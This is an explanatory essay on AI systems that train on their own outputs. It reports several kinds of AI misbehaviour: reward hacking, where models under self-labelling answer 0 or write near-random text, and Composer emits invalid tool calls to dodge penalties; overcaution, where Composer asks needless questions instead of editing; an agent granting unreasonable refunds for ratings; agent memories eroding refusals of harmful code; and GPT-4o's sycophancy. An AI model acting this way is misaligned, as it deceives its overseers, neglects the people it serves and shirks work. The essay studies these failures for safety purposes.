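Developers use *reinforcement learning* to train language models to reason. The model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. This normally requires an answer key or a program that checks the answers. Without one, the developer can let the model answer each problem many times and reward the answers that match the most common one, which serves as a label produced by the model itself.

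TTRL, a method by Zuo and colleagues, trains a model on test problems using the model's own majority answers as labels, without showing it the correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answers on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. After training, even the model's single answers were on average more accurate than its majority answers had been before, so training did more than teach the model to repeat its old majority answers.

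Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same model on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on problems from other competitions. In each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. Its accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level for all three collections, and for two of them the peak was about as high as with training on the correct answers.

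On DAPO, the third collection, accuracy at first rose as quickly as in training with correct answers, but it began to fall after about 400 to 600 steps. At the same time, the reward suddenly rose, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which was an easier way to make its answers agree. Longer training on one of the other collections caused a similar collapse.

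The reward depends only on agreement, so always giving the same answer earns the maximum. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from science problems. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both answers received the full reward because all the other attempts agreed, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen perfect results.

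*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the problem as a theorem about a single question. As training continues, the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 100 percent, whether that answer is right or wrong. If training on one question didn't affect the others, it could therefore strengthen a correct majority answer but never fix a wrong one.

Wilson and colleagues object that the questions are not separate, because every update changes weights that the model uses for all of them. In their measurements, a question's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. One model's majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Updating the model on its majority answers to all the questions still made correct answers more likely for 82 percent of these, because training on the other questions improved the model's reasoning in general.

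This works only if the wrong labels push the model in different directions, so that their effects cancel. Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing 30 percent of correct rewards. When they chose which rewards to reverse at random, the update became smaller but kept its direction. When they used a common rule, rewarding short wrong answers and penalizing long correct ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. A shared pattern in the errors can therefore matter more than their number. The spam filter's errors in the second mailbox all push the threshold the same way, so a larger mailbox would not help.

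Wilson and colleagues measured single updates in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the errors in majority answers largely canceled in all five. In a full training run, however, the model that learned from correct answers still ended with more accurate majority answers. They expect self-made labels to fail when a model's errors have a common cause, such as a widespread misconception, or when the model returns to the same problems until the errors build up.

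Repeated training on the same problems probably does not explain the decline on DAPO, because at 16 problems per step the model would have trained on fewer than 10,000 of the collection's 17,398 problems by step 600. The small batches may have contributed. In one model that Wilson and colleagues measured, the useful part of the update outweighed the random errors only when batches had more than about 40 to 50 problems. But this was a different model, and later updates can cancel earlier random errors.

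Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to choose when. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three models declined sharply when trained with plain majority voting, while a version that also used rephrased questions remained stable. A model that has learned a superficial trick for one wording may answer differently when the question is reworded. However, a model that answers 0 to everything would pass this check, so agreement between wordings cannot replace known answers.

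### When clinicians accept or act on a prediction

In medicine, a model's decision can become a label even if a person makes the final diagnosis. Suppose a model examines chest X-rays for pneumonia, a radiologist writes the reports, and the hospital trains the next model on them. If the radiologist accepts a false alarm, the report records pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have it. The label then depends on the first model's output, even though a radiologist wrote it. Adam and colleagues describe this kind of loop in their study of how clinicians' responses to an imperfect model affect later training data.

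How far the error grows depends on how often radiologists defer to the model. In a simple hypothetical example, they accept a fixed share of the model's false alarms and correct the rest, each new model learns only from the latest reports, and each round of training adds 2 percentage points of false alarms. The excess false-alarm rate then settles at 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5 points if radiologists accept 60 percent of the false alarms, and at 20 points if they accept 90 percent.

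The hospital would not notice the difference by comparing the model with the reports, because the model differs from the reports by 2 points in both cases. The reports contain 3 of the 5 points of false alarms in the first case and 18 of the 20 in the second. To find the real error, some radiologists would have to read X-rays without seeing the model's result.

Treatment creates the opposite problem, because it can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose 40 percent of a group of patients would die without extra care, and 20 percent would die with it. The hospital's model correctly warns about these patients, they receive the care, and 20 percent die. Every label in the new records is correct, but the next model trained on them estimates the group's risk at 20 percent. If the hospital gives extra care only above 25 percent, these patients no longer receive it, and 200 more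 of every 1,000 die.

The deaths enter the next training data and raise the estimate to 40 percent again, so the error does not grow without limit. If the hospital trains each model only on the latest year's data, it treats these patients every second year. If it keeps all its data, the estimate falls more slowly, from 40 percent to 30, 27 and then 25 percent over three years of treatment. The hospital then stops treating these patients for a year and starts again, and in the long run it treats them in about three years out of four. In this case, keeping the old data reduces the harm but does not remove it.

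The hospital could avoid the cycle by recording who received extra care and estimating each patient's risk without it. To do this, it needs data on similar patients who did not receive the care. There are fewer of these patients when staff follow the model's warnings more closely, and the hospital cannot ethically withhold effective care just to improve its data. It can keep using records from before the model was introduced, but these become less reliable as treatments and patients change.

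## How early training limits what a neural network learns later

The order of the data does not affect a simple average. The lender's estimate of the market traders' risk ends at 10.2 percent whether the ten unlucky loans come before or after the 1,000 ordinary ones. Order may matter for a neural network, because each round of training starts from the weights that earlier rounds left behind. Even if the lender later obtained representative data on traders, its network might learn less from that data than a new network would. Early data could then have a lasting effect (premise 4) even when there is far more later data.

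### The same data in a different order

The order of the data affects what a model learns even when the learning rate is constant. Suppose the rate is 5 percent, the estimated default rate starts at 10 percent, and ten of the next 100 loans default. The estimate ends at 0.5 percent if the defaults all come first and at 40 percent if they all come last.

In a *data-ordering attack*, an attacker exploits this effect by controlling only the order of the training data. Neural networks usually train on small batches of examples, and each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. In a random order, many of these pushes cancel out. By grouping batches that push the same way, the attacker can bias the model without changing any examples. Developers normally shuffle their data, which prevents accidental order effects. But a system that learns while in use can't shuffle cases that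 haven't arrived yet, and its own decisions influence which cases arrive first.

Training on all the data in shuffled order may not undo the effects of earlier training on only part of it. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained models on a random half of an image collection and then on all of it. They compared these *warm-started* models with new models trained on the whole collection from the start.

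| Model and images | Accuracy with a new start | Accuracy with a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Neural network, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| Neural network, house numbers (SVHN) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm-started networks fitted their training images as well as the newly initialized networks did, so they were less accurate only on images they had not seen. The first half was a random sample, so unrepresentative data can't explain the difference. Warm starting hardly affected logistic regression, a simpler method common in credit scoring. Logistic regression has a single best solution, which training can approach from any starting point.

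When new images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap between the two kinds of network widened as the data grew. Some training settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting again, apparently because the network first had to forget what it had learned. Ash and Adams found a faster remedy, *shrink and perturb*, which multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. A lender that retrains a neural network every year therefore can't assume that adjusting the old model works as well as training a new one.

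### Too much practice on the first cases

In reinforcement learning, a program often stores the actions it tried and the rewards it received in a *replay buffer*. It trains on these experiences many times, so it uses the earliest ones most. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that a program can learn its first experiences so thoroughly that it fails to learn from later ones. The paper calls this the *primacy bias*.

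In an extreme test, a program had to learn to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the first 100 steps, the researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, then returned to the normal single update per step. The program had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

A second experiment used nine updates per step from the start, and the program again performed poorly. The researchers then gave all the data it had collected to a copy with fresh weights, which soon came close to the best possible performance. The failing program had collected the data it needed but couldn't learn from it.

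Nikishin and colleagues therefore proposed resetting some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Resets raised the average score, taken over the middle half of the results, from 0.38 to 0.48 on 26 Atari games. For two methods of controlling simulated robots, it rose from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Resets helped more when the program trained more on each experience. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled one method's score.

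Emptying the replay buffer at intervals, by contrast, did serious harm. Resetting the network erases what it has learned and rebuilds it from the stored data, whereas the resets in test-time adaptation restored an earlier model. Performance drops briefly after each network reset, which a hospital could not accept in a system that treats patients. The hospital could instead train the new network separately and switch over when it is ready.

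### Poor data during a critical period

Cataracts in infancy can permanently impair a person's sight if doctors remove them too late. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar *critical period* in neural networks. They trained an image classifier on pictures they had blurred by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After some number of epochs, or passes through the training data, they switched to clear pictures and trained for another 160 epochs.

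If the pictures stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high as without the blur. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began at around epoch 30, and little or no damage when it began much later. Replacing the pictures with random noise was less harmful than blurring them. The network learned nothing about pictures from the noise, but it learned from the blurred pictures to treat pictures as having no fine detail.

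*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the same phenomenon in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, where it depends mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

However, when Achille and colleagues turned the early pictures upside down or permuted the labels, the network soon recovered fully once the data were correct. This limits the support for premise 4, because an avalanche effect usually begins with wrong labels or missing cases, not with blurred inputs. A network that starts with wrong labels for traders might recover quickly if it later received correct ones.

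### Networks that gradually stop learning

Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, even if the first data was sound. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave networks a long series of equally difficult, correctly labelled tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. In the preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 percent early on to 77 percent at the 2,000th task, about the level of a much simpler linear network.

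In another test, Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognize five kinds of object, then added five more at a time until there were 100. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to do worse, and it ended 5 percent less accurate than one trained from scratch.

Many units in these networks had become *dormant*, meaning they hardly responded to any input. *Continual backpropagation*, a method that keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units, prevented the loss of accuracy in the test with 100 categories. *L2 regularization*, which keeps the weights small, also helped in many cases.

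In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) examined how far this applies to language models. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of one language before moving to the next. After each cycle of eight, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

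Learning other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. But every model eventually became worse at it, and the smaller ones did so sooner. The researchers estimated that the decline begins after

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

language blocks, where *P* is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation to a model three times as large as any they tested, and the measured changes were small. By their measure, the largest model's ability to learn Vietnamese improved by only a little over 1.5 percent before it began to decline.

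It is unclear how much plasticity an ordinary product loses. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most experiments switch abruptly between tasks, and finds a smaller loss when the data change gradually. Yet Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline in three small models that trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. It took 475 billion tokens before Vietnamese became harder for the largest of these models to learn than it had been at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Gradual change may therefore only delay the problem.

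An operator can't rely on a simple warning sign either. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes another way of partly resetting a network, lists several possible signs, including dormant units and growing weights. But in one model that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined, the average weight shrank over 12 cycles in which the model's ability to learn was already declining. In another, the share of dormant units stopped rising while the decline continued. An operator can measure the problem directly by testing a copy of the model on new data, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese.

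Training settings also affect plasticity. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, makes language models easier to adapt later, sometimes even when it makes them perform worse at first. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that raising the learning rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn.

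### Tuning a language model after long pretraining

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text (*pretraining*), then adjust its behavior with a much smaller set of examples (*fine-tuning*). Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less successful. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on conversations, it scored up to 3 percent lower than the other version on following instructions and about 2 percent lower on several general tests.

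The longer Springer and colleagues pretrained their own smaller models, the more sensitive the models became to changes in their weights, rather than more resistant, so random changes of the same size did more damage. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and the model loses some of its earlier abilities. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces this sensitivity to the common practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Consistent with this, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better results when the learning rate is not lowered.

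Springer and colleagues did not find the problem in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the formula for plasticity loss, which predicts the decline at about 9 trillion tokens for a model of that size. But the two studies measured different things, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Fine-tuned behavior can also revert. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. In similar tests, scores also fell faster at first in larger models and after longer pretraining.

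Ji and colleagues explain this with a theorem. When training on a small new data set changes a model, its fit to each earlier data set worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that set. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast. The theorem relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and they acknowledge that this assumption needs testing. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples.

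The experiments do not prove that the model tends to revert to its pretrained behavior. The second data set trained the model directly on the opposite behavior, so some decline in scores was inevitable. The greater sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found could also explain why scores fell faster after longer pretraining. Either way, a developer who uses a few thousand examples to correct a bias from pretraining should check after every later update that the correction is still there.

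### When new data erase old data

The main objection to applying premise 4 to neural networks is that they are better known for the opposite problem, catastrophic forgetting. If training on new data erases what a network learned from old data, early errors should disappear by themselves.

The training method partly determines whether early or recent data have more influence on a network. Early data tend to have more when the developer trains many times on a few first cases, keeps replaying them, or continues with a learning rate too low to move the weights far. Recent data tend to have more when the network trains only on new cases and each update changes the weights a lot. A network can also forget old tasks while becoming worse at learning new ones.

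The relation between old and new data matters too. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, developed a theory of forgetting in very wide networks. In a simplified version with two tasks, the error on the first task after learning the second is

2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

The first term measures how much the two tasks depend on the same features, and the second measures how much they require the same answers from those features. If the first term is 0.8 and the second is 0.2, the error is 1.2. If both are 0.8 or both are 0, the error is zero. Forgetting is therefore strongest when new cases look like the old ones but require different answers.

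The formula suggests that the lender's network would readily forget its error about traders if the new data contained many traders who repaid, because these cases would share the relevant features with the ten unlucky loans and contradict them. But a lender that refuses all traders gets no such cases. If its new loans depend on other features, they conflict little with what the network learned about traders, and the error remains. If it records refused traders as bad risks, the new cases strengthen the error because they have the same features and the same wrong answer. Shan and colleagues did not study data of this kind, so this is only an application of their formula.

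Loans to other people may still change the estimated risk of traders by accident. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* explains that networks tend to reuse what they have learned when a new task resembles an old one, which speeds up learning but can damage the old knowledge. New loans to shopkeepers could therefore lower the estimated risk of traders enough for the lender to accept some and discover its mistake. They could equally raise the estimate for another group that the lender had judged correctly, and the lender would then stop lending to them.

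Forgetting can also erase what a network learned from the data that keeps an error from growing. Suppose a spam filter starts with 10,000 independently labeled messages and adds 1,000 of its own decisions each month. After a year, independent labels still make up 45 percent of the collection. But a network that continues training only on the latest month's messages uses none of those labels, and the more it forgets, the more it depends on its own decisions.

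Nikishin and colleagues argue that overfitting to early data does more harm in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training because the program collects its own data. A program that performs badly gathers worse data, which makes it harder to improve. Resetting the network helped in their experiments because the stored data were good enough to learn from, and the simulator had given every action its correct reward. The lender has no such record for the traders it refused, so a new network trained on the same loans would have no better evidence about them.

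## How language-model systems adapt while in use

A network can lose plasticity or forget old data only while its weights are changing. The weights of most widely used language models stop changing at release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that praising a chatbot does not change its weights. A chatbot can remember a user's preferences only because the company behind it stores information from earlier chats in a separate database, where the system can look it up. A 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint also describes weights as fixed after release.

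Researchers have built models that keep learning. Google's Titans design adds a small module to a frozen model and updates the module's weights whenever something unexpected happens. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had models write their own training notes and update their weights with them. According to a columnist in Mint, this let a model with a billion parameters solve over 70 percent of a set of puzzles, up from none. The columnist expects companies to release such models and suspects that safety concerns are holding them back. A model may forget its safety training as its weights change, and the results of tests done before its release would no longer describe it.

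Cursor, a code editor, already comes close to learning from its own decisions while in use. Its maker retrains some of the models behind it on users' reactions and replaces them several times a day. Many other systems keep the same weights but reuse their own earlier output, either from a store of past actions or from earlier in the same conversation.

### Agents that imitate their own records

An *agent* is a system in which a language model carries out tasks, for example by writing and running code. Many agents save each task along with what they did. When a similar task arrives, they add the old task and action to the model's input as an example.

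In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents on 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks each. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved under four rules for storing new examples.

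| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that a comparison with the correct answer confirmed | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. Xiong and colleagues trace this to what they call *experience-following*. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, including its mistakes. The agent then stored the new answer, so it could repeat those mistakes on later tasks.

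To measure how errors spread, researchers compared the driving agent with a version that looked up the same examples but saw the correct path in each. When the agent stored everything, or relied on a language model to judge its work, the gap between the two widened over time. When it stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than the version with perfect examples.

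The widening gap shows that the total error grew, but not that copying made each mistake larger. The driving agent started with 180 correct examples and ended with more than 2,100 examples in total, so over 90 percent of its final memory came from its own work. The share *s* in the amplification formula therefore rose from zero to above 0.9, which alone would increase the error even if the agent copied every mistake at its original size.

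Premise 1 holds for the labels, because the agent's own actions become examples for later tasks, but not for the cases, because the tasks arrived in a fixed order whatever the agent did. Premise 2 holds when the agent stores everything and follows it without checking. The strictest rule removes premise 2 by letting the agent store its own work only after it passes an independent check. About 85 percent of the driving agent's memory still came from its own work under this rule. The researchers used an answer key for the check, but an operator would have to pay a human reviewer.

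Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but the results are mixed. For the health-record agent, the judge only had to signal that a task was complete. The agent stored about 1,780 new answers this way but answered only about 750 questions correctly in the whole run, so more than half of the stored answers must have been wrong. Even so, accuracy was almost twice as high as with nothing new in memory. Code that produces a wrong answer may still show the agent how to query the database. The driving agent stored at least 240 failures among 981 new records, and it did worse than with its original examples alone. It looked up only one example per task, so no other example could offset a bad one.

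Xiong and colleagues also let the agents delete examples they had used at least five times with poor results. With the answer key as judge, this raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on health records and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks. With a language model as judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, well below that of the agent that stored nothing new. A poor judge can therefore do harm by deleting good examples as well as by admitting bad ones.

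The quality of the first examples also mattered. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting memory, its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even if it stored nothing new. This shows that early errors can persist in a fixed memory. Fully testing premise 4 would also have required adding many good examples later to see whether the early damage disappeared.

### When past success is a bad guide

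A stored action can also be wrong for the next case even if it earned real praise. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the word *misevolution* for harmful changes in agents that try to improve themselves. In one experiment, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior remained stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe answers jumped. According to the records, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

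This is one of the closest published examples of a single event setting off an avalanche effect in an agent's memory. The rating was genuine, but it measured the customer's satisfaction, not the interests of the company that paid for the refund. More refunds would bring more good ratings, which would add more examples in favor of refunds. The experiment used only ten test requests, so each one changes the measured rate by ten percentage points, and the results do not establish how often such a jump would happen.

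The timing also conflicts with premise 4. The agent had already completed 50 rounds, so a running average would have given the refund a weight of only about 2 percent. But an agent that looks up a few similar cases gives each of them a large weight, no matter how many unrelated cases are in its memory. Its protection against bad luck depends on how many good examples it has for that kind of request, so it may still be as inexperienced with unusual requests after months of use as it was at the start.

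Shao and colleagues then tested seven language models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote the agent's memories by hand. In these memories, an action had often succeeded, but in the new case it would harm the user or the company. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action more than 60 percent of the time, but never did so without the memories. In one case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the average rate of unsafe choices from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Because the memories were handwritten, the tests show how strongly models follow past success but not how often agents would collect such misleading histories on their own.

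Memories can also weaken a model's safety training. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming problems and let it save strategies from its work as memories. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 percent without these memories to 54.4 percent with them. Telling it to treat the memories as references raised the rate to 66.9 percent. The study compared refusals only before and after, so it can't show whether they fell further with each round. In a separate test, models that retrained their weights on tasks they had made up gradually became less safe over 200 steps.

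Agents can also pass on errors through the software tools they write. In 25 test cases, an agent first had a harmless job, such as unpacking a file archive, and then a similar job in which an attacker might have tampered with the file. Averaged over eight language models, 65.5 percent of the second jobs ended unsafely. In 34.5 percent of all second jobs, the tool from the first job was vulnerable, so the early mistake carried over. In the other 31 percent, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, which would count as a new mistake. Because the test had only two steps, it shows that errors can persist, but not that they grow.

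One experiment suggests how an error could grow at each step. Shao and colleagues let software improve the procedure an agent followed when writing code. Under the resulting procedure, the agent wrote three solutions and selected one. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, partly because the selection step tended to favor more detailed solutions, which could also be more dangerous. In the amplification formula, such a selection rule has an *a* above 1. If the agent also stored the selected solutions and imitated them later, the preference could reinforce itself, but the researchers did not test this combination.

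### Retraining several times a day

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

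In a simplified version of the method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model should therefore make the suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors.

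This is one-sided feedback, because the reward for showing nothing is 0 whether or not the programmer would have accepted the suggestion. If the model wrongly stops suggesting something useful, it gets no evidence of its mistake, like the lender that refuses all market traders. The training method reduces this problem by letting the model choose partly at random, then making choices with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

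How well this works depends on how often the model still makes the suggestion. Suppose it does so with probability *q*, which is set by a single adjustable number. The average correction is then proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − 0.25). If programmers would accept 40 percent of these suggestions, the average correction is always in the right direction. But it is about 25 times as slow when *q* is 1 percent as when *q* is 50 percent, and it stops when *q* is zero. In this simple model, the error of wrongly withholding a suggestion therefore fades slowly or persists, but doesn't grow. In the real model, similar situations share weights, which could either help or hurt.

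The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over similar requests, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Programmers saw far fewer unwanted suggestions, which was the purpose of the update. But the figures don't show how many useful suggestions the model withheld, because better suggestions elsewhere could have made up for them.

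In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for serious declines in performance. In a comparative test with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. They also describe two faults, both caused by gaps in the data.

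The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid commands. On tasks that Composer would probably fail, an ordinary attempt could earn a negative reward, but an invalid command avoided it because Cursor discarded the example. Training therefore favored invalid commands on hard tasks. Cursor corrected this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

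In the second, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so training led it to ask the user a question whenever an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, but the reward was flawed and never discouraged Composer from asking more. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of edits falls steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

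This fault is closer to an avalanche effect than Tab's withheld suggestions are. Composer's decisions determined which outcomes the company could see (premise 1), the training treated those outcomes as a fair account of its performance (premise 2), and the unwanted behavior became more frequent with further updates (premise 3). But the fault did not depend on early bad luck. The flaw in the reward would have pushed Composer in the same direction after any start, so the case does not support premise 4.

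Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, because people who want to get work done will notice when a model cheats. That is true only if users' reactions reach the training data. In both cases, the behavior spread because it avoided situations where Cursor recorded a failure.

Cursor updates its model often, training each version almost entirely on data from that same version, because data from older versions would make the training less accurate and could push a behavior past the point where it helps. Older data therefore do little to limit a drift in a new direction. But frequent updates also let the company test a correction within hours, whereas a lender that retrains once a year would have to wait for its next update.

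### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings contributed to a better-known failure at OpenAI, though not through a rapid series of updates. In April 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

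Besides adding a reward based on ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

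The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, based on their ratings and other measures. The automatic tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users' reactions and released the update.

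OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had the old weights.

The case supports premise 2, since the training treated approval as a sign of quality. But it involved a single update, so it does not demonstrate an avalanche effect. An avalanche effect would have required users to rate the more flattering answers and OpenAI to train the next model on those ratings. The case also does not fit premise 4, because ChatGPT had been using GPT-4o for almost a year and the model had already gone through several major updates.

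### First answers in a conversation

A chatbot's mistakes can lead to more mistakes even when nobody retrains it or saves anything, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next one. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 15 language models and 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems. The models received each task either in full or one detail per message.

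In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour and he gains only 12. The test measures whether the model corrects itself once it has all the details.

On average, performance was 39 percent lower when the models received the details one at a time, but only about 5 percent lower when they received the same list in a single message, so the wording of the details was not the main cause. Most of the drop came from lower reliability. The best results for each task were 16 percent lower, while the gap between the best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. Two models that reason at length before answering had the same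 problem.

In the coding and arithmetic tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The comparison was not controlled, so the models may have waited longer on tasks they understood better.

Laban and Hayashi found stronger evidence in another test, in which they repeated all the details in one message at the end of the conversation. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without that message, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list of details at the start of a new conversation. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the model had all the information. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was about 18 points.

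Within a conversation, the four premises apply only by analogy, because the model's weights do not change. The model gives its first answer when the user has provided the least information, and that answer becomes part of its later input. Laban and Hayashi suggest that long answers make it harder for the model to separate its own assumptions from what the user asked for. They found that wrong answers persist and that later answers become bloated, but they did not measure whether the error grows with each message. The error normally disappears when the user starts a new conversation, unlike an error in stored memories or weights.

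The users in these experiments were also language models, but the researchers checked 200 of the conversations and found that mistakes by the simulated user or the automatic scoring rarely disadvantaged the tested model. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be larger or smaller in current ones.

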